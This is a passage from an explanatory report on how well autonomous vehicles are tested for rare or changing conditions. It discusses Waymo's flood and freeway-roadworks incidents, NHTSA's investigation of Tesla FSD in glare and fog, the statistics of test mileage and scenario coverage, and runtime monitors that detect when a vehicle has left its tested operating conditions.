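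The car on Oak Street stopped, as the car in San Antonio should have done. This may not reflect progress, because nothing published connects the difference to a change in the software, and the roads were different. Stopping was also only part of the right response. A human driver in that position would probably have moved to the shallowest lane or turned round. But human drivers misjudged the water too, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in another part of the city that morning.

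The San Antonio failure came mainly from a poor decision rule. The car had the information it needed and drove on, and it would presumably have done the same if the flood had come during testing. Distribution shift can still explain why the fault surfaced when it did, since a stormy season brings more floods per mile than most test driving does. In Atlanta, the interim remedy also depended on some warning of bad weather, and this storm flooded the streets too quickly for it to work. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather forecast can predict.

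### Roadworks on freeways

According to a spokesperson cited in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company began carrying paying passengers on them in November 2025. Most of a freeway stays the same from one day to the next, but with roadworks, a lane that was safe to use in the afternoon may have workers standing in it at night.

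The first recorded events happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

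Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. His account fits a conflict between hazards. If another vehicle cuts in at a merge, software that ranks a collision with it as the more urgent hazard can treat a gap in the cones as an escape route. The Next Web quotes a passenger who posted that the car had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks, with police in pursuit.

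| Date in 2026 | Place | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed a ramp-closure sign and entered planned roadworks |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | Bay Area | 7 cars | Drove between cones into a lane under construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not specified | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Not specified | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

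The thirteen spring events may reflect far fewer than thirteen separate mistakes. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a road layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. The five events on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area look like such repeats, although the filing doesn't give the number of sites.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation systems, the ones that can drive on freeways without a human. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car down when it might be inside a closure. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks earlier and give more remote assistance to cars that entered them. It began updating the fleet on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

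The fix didn't stop the events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the autumn figures in the table from Waymo's later recall documents, which count eleven events in the 40 days to 9 November. The spring filing lists thirteen in 38 days. The counts are similar, but neither comes with the number of freeway miles or closures that the cars passed, and the June filing also refers to "other events" that it doesn't list. If the fleet drove much more on freeways in the autumn, the rate per mile may have fallen considerably, though it was still too high for the state of California.

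California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame despite earlier corrective actions. It also cited a car on Highway 280 that tried to pass police officers running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers.

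The June update may not have applied to the traffic break. It improved the response to emergency vehicles only where a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the same weakness could remain elsewhere. The accounts of the Highway 280 incident mention no roadworks.

Waymo then halted freeway driving across the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California's freeways without a human on board, the company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, it plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

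On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and is still working on a remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

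Rivers says each November recall covered 4,488 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave the figure as 3,871, which probably came from the June filing, where the same number appears.

The failures at roadworks involved both distribution shift and poor design. Cones, signs and narrowed lanes come in so many arrangements that a car will regularly encounter one its makers never tested, which could explain why the Phoenix cars failed to recognise closures. But roadworks are among the most predictable changes on a freeway, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance. Ranking other hazards above a closed lane was a design error, and would have been in any city or season. Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area events joins the two causes with "and/or", so the filing doesn't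 show how many of the seven cars failed to recognise the roadworks and how many recognised them but drove in anyway.

A fix can fail without any change in the environment. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after many incidents in which they passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. School buses with flashing red lights are a routine part of American traffic.

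### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a human has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Earlier versions used cameras and radar, but in mid-2021 Tesla began switching to cameras alone. As part of the change, it introduced software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating this warning system since October 2024.

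NHTSA ended the first phase of its investigation and opened a second on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

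The braking formula gives a rough estimate of how early a warning must come. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 44 metres before braking. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car needs another 61 metres to stop. The driver therefore needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would hit a stationary vehicle to avoid it by braking alone. An alert in the last second can't prevent that collision, although it might reduce the speed of impact.

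The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted the required crash report seven months later and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In March, the regulator still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

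The second phase covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first. NHTSA now has concerns about the updated warning system as well as the original, and is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so the true number of crashes could be higher.

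In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that would show whether FSD had ever worked well in these conditions. It wanted the maximum distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert. It also asked for tests of a camera technique that Tesla had described in April 2025 as eliminating the effect of glare. Finally, it requested the emails, test records and other material behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had handed over earlier. The document isn't public, so its title is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed.

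Tesla had until 12 August to answer, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The investigation still appears to be open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, by the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), treated it as open on 5 December, but the article is machine-written and a weak source. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis, the formal name for the second phase, before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

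On the evidence so far, distribution shift explains less here than in the other cases. Low sun and fog are familiar conditions, and nobody has shown that they became more common. The documented change was to the car. Tesla removed the radar and relied on the warning system to tell drivers when the cameras were performing poorly, so evidence from cars with radar could no longer show how the new arrangement would perform in glare or fog. It is not known whether the cars crash more in these conditions than they would have with radar. The monthly mileage requested from Tesla in the July letter is broken down by driving mode and vehicle model, but calculating a crash rate for glare or fog would require the miles driven in each.

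## Can testing cover the full operational envelope?

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and some of them still drove into floodwater or closed freeway lanes. Even a large total can include few miles in any one rare condition, so testers also look for ways to test in those conditions without waiting for them to occur on the road.

### How many miles are enough?

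Suppose a car fails with the same small probability F in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is then (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>. After n miles without a failure, testers can reject any value of F that would have made such a run unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − F)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − F) ≈ −3. For small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

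F ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they do at least as well. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. People have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that driverless cars do at least as well. RAND's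 *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it may be impossible to measure the cars' death rate accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

These figures assume that F stays constant, but it changes when a company updates its software or when the mix of driving conditions changes. The rule also gives a much weaker result for a single condition than for driving as a whole. The table shows what 10 million miles without a failure would establish.

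| Exposure to the condition | Miles in the condition | Upper limit on failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (all driving) | 10,000,000 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 300 |

If a car completes 10 million test miles without a failure, and 1% of those miles are in night rain, the tests show that it fails less than 0.3 times per million miles overall but only that it fails less than 30 times per million miles of night rain. If night rain then grows to 6% of driving, it could contribute up to 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 failures per million miles driven, six times the overall limit. Lowering the limit for night rain to 0.3 would take 10 million failure-free miles of night rain, or a billion miles of driving if night rain is still 1% of the total.

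### Choosing scenarios instead of counting miles

A tester who picks scenarios deliberately can reach rare conditions much sooner. Testers can measure coverage, the share of the operational envelope their tests have reached, by dividing each factor, such as rainfall or traffic density, into a few levels and counting how many combinations have been tested. Ten factors with two levels each give only 1,024 combinations, but ten with four levels each give 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million. At one minute per test, a single simulator would need about two years to run them all. An eleventh factor with four levels would raise that to about eight years.

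*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that each road layout, such as a roundabout or a motorway, has to be tested in changing weather and with many different numbers, positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles. It adds that without a meaningful way to choose among these combinations, even a very large number of random simulated miles is poor evidence.

Combination testing reduces the number of tests by covering every small group of conditions instead of every full combination. Suppose a tester varies weather, time of day and traffic, with two levels each. Covering every full combination takes eight tests, but four can cover every pair of conditions.

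| Test | Weather | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Sparse |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Dense |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Dense |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Sparse |

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen number of conditions, such as every pair. An array that covers every pair might include rain at night, rain in dense traffic, and dense traffic at night, but never all three together. A car that fails only on rainy nights in dense traffic would then pass every test.

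*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of combinations of t values as

CC<sup>t</sup>(D) = |D<sup>t</sup>| / |U<sup>t</sup>|

where D<sup>t</sup> contains the combinations that appear in the data and U<sup>t</sup> contains all the valid ones. The four tests above score 12/12 for pairs and 4/8 for triples. The paper also defines a measure for comparing two data sets, namely the share of the combinations found in operation that are missing from the training data. In the earlier example of rain that moved from day to night, the second season contains three pairs of weather and light (dry days, dry nights and wet nights), and one of those three is new.

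Testing only pairs of factor values is a low standard. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises the US measurement agency's studies from 1999 to 2004, which found that one or two factors triggered most software failures and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. NIST therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six values. With ten factors at four levels, a few dozen tests can cover all pairs, while covering all combinations of six takes at least 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, which is still far below the roughly one million needed to cover every combination of all ten.

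There is some evidence that combination testing works for driving software. *ComOpT* (2021) used it on Baidu's Apollo and found cases in which Apollo hit pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering all three-way combinations found every type of fault, while random and search-based tests missed some types in some experiments. The same page attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

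However, NIST's rule about six factors comes from conventional software, in which a fault often lies in a branch of code that runs only when a few conditions hold. A neural network's output can depend on thousands of pixels at once, and NIST calls testing such systems an unsolved problem. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends covering arrays mainly as a supplement to methods such as random sampling, because a fault may depend on more factors than the array combines.

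Viswanadha (2025), in *Closing the Gaps*, explains that testers also have to sort continuous quantities into groups, such as low, medium and high speed. One test at 30 mph may stand for everything from 20 to 40 mph and miss a failure that occurs only at 36 mph. Viswanadha works for Applied Intuition, which sells software for measuring coverage, and says that 100% coverage is rarely possible or necessary.

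### A coverage score depends on its list

A test suite can reach 100% coverage without containing any bad weather. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, analysed drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and labelled them with 18 tags. Every tag appeared at least ten times in every category, which gave full coverage at that level. But the tags described only the type, position, relative speed and movements of surrounding vehicles, so the weather in the recordings had no effect on the score.

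Another of their measures is the share of recorded time that falls within at least one listed scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no surrounding vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions, often because there was no vehicle nearby. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100%. The measure was useful because it revealed a gap in the list, but it could reveal only gaps among events that the drones had recorded.

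*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of vehicle speed because its scenarios included all seven speed ranges on its list. The "ODD Coverage Score" in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods of generating scenarios on six dimensions, including road type, the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, and regional traffic rules. Weather is not one of the six, so a method that generates only dry-weather scenarios could presumably receive the highest score.

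No score of this kind reflects a dimension missing from the list, because the list determines both which tests count and the total they are compared with. If nobody lists wildfire smoke, leaving it out of the tests doesn't lower the score. According to Christensen and colleagues, descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) are often incomplete because operating conditions are hard to define. A high score is therefore good evidence that testers worked through their list, but not that the list was long enough. It also doesn't show whether the tests contain each condition in realistic proportions.

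### How likely is the next scenario to be new?

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a list has missed. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After someone has drawn n balls, putting each one back, what is the chance that the next has a colour they haven't seen? Good and Turing's estimate, published in 1953, is

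chance of a new type ≈ f<sub>1</sub> / n

where f<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why, pick one of the n draws at random and set it aside. Its colour is missing from the rest only if it was the sole ball of that colour, and the chance of that is f<sub>1</sub>/n. The next draw should be new about as often. If a fleet records 10,000 scenarios and 120 types occur only once, then about 1.2% of future scenarios should be of a type it has never recorded.

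The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. In 1,533 short recordings they counted 14 types when they distinguished only activities, 44 when they added the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. With a finer definition, about 95% of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples. They found a similar percentage in the records of 275 hospital admissions and took the agreement as a sign that the method is general. The agreement may just reflect small samples sorted into fine categories. If every recording is its own type, Good and Turing's formula gives 100%.

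An engineer can still use the estimate to compare two data sets sorted in the same way, or to check whether new recordings are becoming less surprising. But the estimate assumes that future scenarios come from the same distribution as past ones. If a fleet records only in summer, the estimate predicts how often next week's summer driving will contain something new, but not how often winter driving will. It also doesn't show which of the new scenarios would be dangerous.

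Finding dangerous operating conditions can take extremely long if there are many kinds and each is rare. In the international standard *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (SOTIF), a triggering condition is one in which a system performs inadequately despite having no fault. Developers can repeatedly look for these conditions and fix how the system handles each one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the triggering conditions have a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds together account for much of the risk, finding enough of them before deployment may be too expensive.

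Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of triggering condition and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. It then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles of testing, the developers would have met about 6,300 kinds. Even if they fixed every one perfectly, the car would still meet one of the remaining 3,700 about every 27,000 miles. A change of environment could add more kinds.

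### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) had a test space small enough to run in full, which is rare. It tested G-Maneuver, a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. The manoeuvre might one day help a car avoid a collision when braking can't.

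The controller divides the turn into five phases, each with a fixed steering, pedal and gear command. Its developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from a single starting state, where it had a reported success rate of 90.11%. The new study ran it in the CARLA driving simulator for every combination of six factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 seconds |
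| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14 or 18 metres per second |
| Change of heading at which the car steers back | 75, 90 or 105 degrees |
| Time of day | Day, night |
| Driving time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5 or 10 seconds |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials. In 215 of them (18.7%), the car completed the turn, ending within 10 degrees of a full reversal. The researchers accepted only the 195 trials (16.9%) in which it had also stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed back control. It turned too little in 666 trials and too far in 271.

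Most of the fall from 90.11% to 16.9% had causes other than bad weather, since the overall acceptance rate was only 20.1% even in clear weather. Two of the six factors, the speed and heading at which the controller switches phase, are the controller's own settings, so changing them changes the system rather than its environment. Six of the twelve combinations of these settings produced no accepted trials, while the best had an acceptance rate of 56.2%.

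The wait before the manoeuvre also had a large effect. No trial with a half-second wait was accepted, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension after the software placed it on the road. Without those trials, the acceptance rate for the best pair of settings rises to 75%. This somewhat overstates the controller's performance, because the best pair was chosen after the results were known, but it is much closer to the original 90%.

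The road was slipperiest in rain, yet the acceptance rate was 22.6%, slightly better than in clear weather. In fog it was only 4.9%, but the cars in those trials were already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the manoeuvre began, so the effect of fog can't be separated from that of the initial speed. The test involved no perception, so fog could not have affected the controller's view of the road. The time of day and the driving time afterwards made almost no difference, as the researchers had expected. Without those two variables, the 1,152 trials cover only 192 physically different conditions, each run six times.

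Chandra Shekar and colleagues then checked how many of the accepted trials an adaptive search would have found without running the whole grid. The search began with the extreme values of each factor. Wherever one trial passed and another failed, it tested points between them to locate the boundary. It also tested the middle of the grid and the neighbours of every accepted trial. It stopped after 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid, having found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. A random selection of the same size would have found about 107.

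The search tested every level of every factor, so its coverage score was 100%. Yet it left one of the twelve pairs of switching settings untested and missed two small regions in which the manoeuvre occasionally worked. Missing a few safe conditions in a mostly unsafe space does no harm, but in a car that is mostly safe, the same kind of search could miss a small group of dangerous conditions and still score 100%.

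The pass mark also mattered. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and counted movement after the controller had handed back control. One pair of settings scored highest, at 54.2%, although none of its trials completed the turn while the controller was active. Even with complete coverage, this pass mark would have led engineers to choose one of the worst settings.

### Making rare events common

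An adversarial search algorithm looks for failures by changing the scenario, for example by making another car cut in later and closer, and keeping the changes that bring the tested car nearer to a crash. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that this kind of optimisation mostly produces hazardous scenarios, while combination testing produces both hazardous and harmless ones. A failure found by adversarial search is a real weakness if the scenario is physically possible. But the number of failures depends on how hard the algorithm searched, so it can't be turned into a failure rate.

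Rare-event sampling keeps track of the frequencies so that it can estimate a rate. The method in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, starts with a simulation of ordinary traffic. At each moment, it looks for the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a crash, taking into account both how often drivers make a dangerous move and how likely that move is to end in a collision. It then makes the move far more frequent. To compensate, each simulated drive x gets the weight

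W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the drive's probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Suppose one driver in 10,000 runs a particular red light, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. A crash that follows then counts as one thousandth of a crash.

This method also uses importance weighting, but with tests chosen to suit it. Testers deliberately make dangerous events more common than they are on the road, so each failure has a small weight and the estimate varies less than one from old road tests.

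In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, from about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track in Michigan. The test also revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for, which the developers fixed. At a small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path around another vehicle and then stopped permanently.

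The driving system crashed about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would also have found plenty of crashes. A car about as safe as a human driver would be a harder test of the method, because with very few real failures, an error in the assumed frequencies could go unnoticed. In an earlier test of the same system, *TeraSim* (2025) reported a crash rate about 2,000 times that of human drivers. More than half of the difference between the two ratios comes from the human crash rate used, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier test and 3.00 in the later one.

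The weights also depend on P, the assumed behaviour of ordinary traffic. If one driver in 2,000 runs the red light rather than one in 10,000, crashes from this cause are five times as frequent as estimated. When traffic changes, engineers who learn the new frequency can correct the weights without rerunning the simulation, but they can't do this for kinds of behaviour that the simulation left out.

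Liu and colleagues model human error by making each simulated driver occasionally ignore a nearby vehicle. They adjusted the frequencies of these errors until the simulated crashes matched real ones. The simulated human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles is close to the real rate of 3.00, but this mainly shows that the adjustment worked. Their method also uses a model of a human driver to identify dangerous moves, so it does not focus testing on situations that people handle easily, even if a driverless car fails in them.

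The researchers also ran 14 driving tasks as separate scenarios, and Autoware.Universe passed six. They generalized from a limited number of tests to a whole task by assuming that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* disputes the related assumption that success in the hardest situations guarantees success in easier ones. The roundabout fault supports this doubt, because it appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position.

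These tests don't measure the effect of weather, because the simulated driving took place by day in sunny or cloudy conditions, and the researchers bypassed the perception software by giving the planner the true position of every vehicle. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) doesn't weight its scenarios by how often they occur, because the aim is to check specific abilities rather than to estimate a crash rate. A change in those frequencies therefore can't make the results wrong, but the results also can't show how much the overall crash rate will rise.

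### Simulating weather that has not happened yet

Developers can simulate weather in places where their fleet has never driven in it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) gives the example of snow in New Orleans, which the company calls a once-in-100-year event. Newer simulators use world models, networks trained to generate what a car's sensors would record next. A developer could use one to simulate fog on a street where the fleet has driven only in sunshine.

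A generated scenario is evidence only if it could happen. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore includes validity among the features it records for each scenario, alongside operating conditions, interactions, risk, behaviour and type of failure. Its coverage score combines single features with pairs of features, using weights the testers choose. A validity check can catch a car that drives through a wall, but snow that looks right to people and reflects a lidar pulse incorrectly is harder to catch. Mohamed and Huang's fog experiment showed that an image people find convincing may be of little use to a detector.

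World models have a training distribution too. A model trained on thousands of snowy streets can probably generate a plausible snowy New Orleans. It has much less relevant training data for a combination of volcanic ash and rain, and an engineer without real recordings can't easily tell which parts of the output that data doesn't support. Generating a storm also doesn't show how often storms occur, so engineers have to get that figure from weather records.

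The stunt-driving study shows why realism has to be checked separately for each quantity. In two J-turns, a real Mini Cooper turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But the simulator gave peak sideways accelerations 3.5 to 11 times as high as the real ones and only about a tenth of the body roll. Engineers could use this simulator to study how far the car turns, but not the forces involved. The errors in those forces also cast doubt on the finding that rain made no difference, since rain acts on the car through the forces at its tyres.

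### Expanding in stages

If neither road miles nor simulation can establish how a car will perform in new weather, a company can start operating in that weather gradually. Waymo describes four steps for snow: studying the conditions, adapting the system, validating it, and expanding the service with limits based on local conditions. It treats falling snow, slush, ice, tyre tracks and ploughed roads as separate conditions. The company says its cars have driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It stages extreme events, such as losing grip on ice, on closed courses, and uses simulation to continue testing after the snow has melted.

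By the rule of three, 50,000 snowy miles without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in all conditions, so the road miles alone are far from enough. Waymo doesn't say how many failures occurred in those miles, and the post is partly advertising. Combining the three settings is still sensible because none can replace the others.

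Simple arithmetic also supports expanding in stages. After n miles without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so another n miles should produce at most about three failures on average. If none occurs, the company has 2n miles of evidence and can drive another 2n at the same maximum risk. Starting from 50,000 miles, five doublings give 1.6 million miles, enough to show that the rate is probably no higher than the human crash rate. A company that opened its service to all snow at once would take on far more risk before it learned how often its vehicles fail there.

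In practice, progress will be slower. Winter ends after a few months, and a major software update in the summer may make the earlier miles less relevant. Miles driven in light snow on a ploughed road are weak evidence about driving on ice, so the mile count has to start again with each new kind of condition. One failure should stop the expansion until engineers understand what went wrong.

Staged introduction works best for weather that comes with some warning and that the company can avoid. In its October 2025 post, Waymo listed rain among the conditions its cars already handled. Six months later, one of them drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Rain and standing water are different conditions, and a company can't gradually introduce its cars to a flood that covers a road within minutes. Small early stages also don't reveal problems that appear only at scale, such as the backlog of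 requests during the San Francisco blackout.

### Which parts of the envelope can testing reach?

Whether road testing can cover a condition depends on how common the condition is, how large the fleet is, and what failure rate the fleet has to demonstrate. For example, to show that it fails less than once per million miles in a given condition, a fleet needs to drive 3 million miles in that condition without a failure. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year can do this within a year if the condition makes up at least 3% of its driving. Darkness and ordinary rain easily exceed that share in most cities. A condition that makes up 0.1% of driving would take 30 years, by which time both the software and the traffic would have changed.

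Engineers can use closed courses and simulation to test rarer conditions they have thought of, such as dense fog, ice or a closed lane at night. These tests can find serious faults and show that a repair works. They can also support an estimate of the failure rate if the simulator is realistic and somebody has measured how often the condition occurs. Combination tests can cover groups of four or five listed conditions at a reasonable cost. A company has little excuse for missing failures in conditions its engineers could list, especially one as foreseeable as planned roadworks.

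Testing can't establish a failure rate for conditions that nobody has listed or recorded, and no coverage score can show how many such conditions there are. Testing also can't determine what mix of conditions cars will meet in the future. A company that has tested everything on its list still has to check, while its cars are driving, whether the list now leaves out conditions they encounter.

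## Can a system tell that it has left the conditions it was tested in?

While a car or aircraft is in use, a runtime monitor checks whether conditions or performance are still acceptable. A perfect monitor would make gaps in testing much less serious, because the vehicle could slow down or hand over control whenever its test results stopped applying.

### Three separate questions

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three checks that researchers often run together. An ODD monitor checks whether current conditions lie within the operational design domain. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input, such as a camera image, resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is giving a wrong answer, however familiar the input is. The answers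 can differ:

| Example | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Correct output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft approaches slightly too far to one side, but its camera system finds the runway | No | Yes | Yes |
| A car detects a new type of scooter | Yes | No | Yes |
| A car misses a cyclist at noon on a street used in its tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| A car made for Europe misreads a Chinese traffic sign | No | No | No |

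*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that labelled 94% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and 80% when the researchers doubled the brightness. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all the brightened photographs, including the 80% that the classifier gets right, and accept all the ordinary ones, including the 6% that it gets wrong.

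### Checking conditions against the ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measurements with limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) chooses what to measure for a self-parking car by working backwards from possible accidents to the conditions that contribute to them. On its scale, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog is in the thickest class when visibility is below 60 metres. The paper also uses an algorithm to learn combined limits from simulated drives, but the resulting rules contradict each other. In the same light and fog, one rule puts every speed above 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h if rain is below a certain level. Engineers would have to check such limits by hand.

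A monitor can check only the conditions it can measure. Dario and colleagues built one for a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The system's operational design domain requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but their data included no weather records. The monitor therefore checked only the aircraft's position and angle, and would have accepted an approach in fog from an acceptable position and angle.

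Cars can estimate the weather from their own cameras, but different weather can produce almost the same picture. Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) show two nearly identical simulated images from very different weather in *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*. They trained networks to output a range of plausible values for cloud, fog, rain, sun height, wind and puddles instead of a single estimate. All nine networks were overconfident, meaning the true weather fell outside their ranges too often.

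On-board sensors also give little notice, since they measure conditions that the car has already reached or is about to reach. Maps and weather services cover more of the road ahead. A map can mark a low underpass, but it is only as current as its last update. A weather report is already some minutes old when it arrives, and it averages over an area. Suppose a service reports rain every ten minutes for squares five kilometres wide. A storm moving at 40 km/h travels nearly seven kilometres between reports, so a car can drive into a cloudburst that the latest report placed in the next square. An average over 25 square kilometres also can't show whether one 30-metre underpass is flooded. In Atlanta, Waymo's car reached the flood before any alert had been issued.

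### How OOD detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags inputs whose scores fall beyond a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that a small share of familiar inputs, say 5%, triggers a false alarm.

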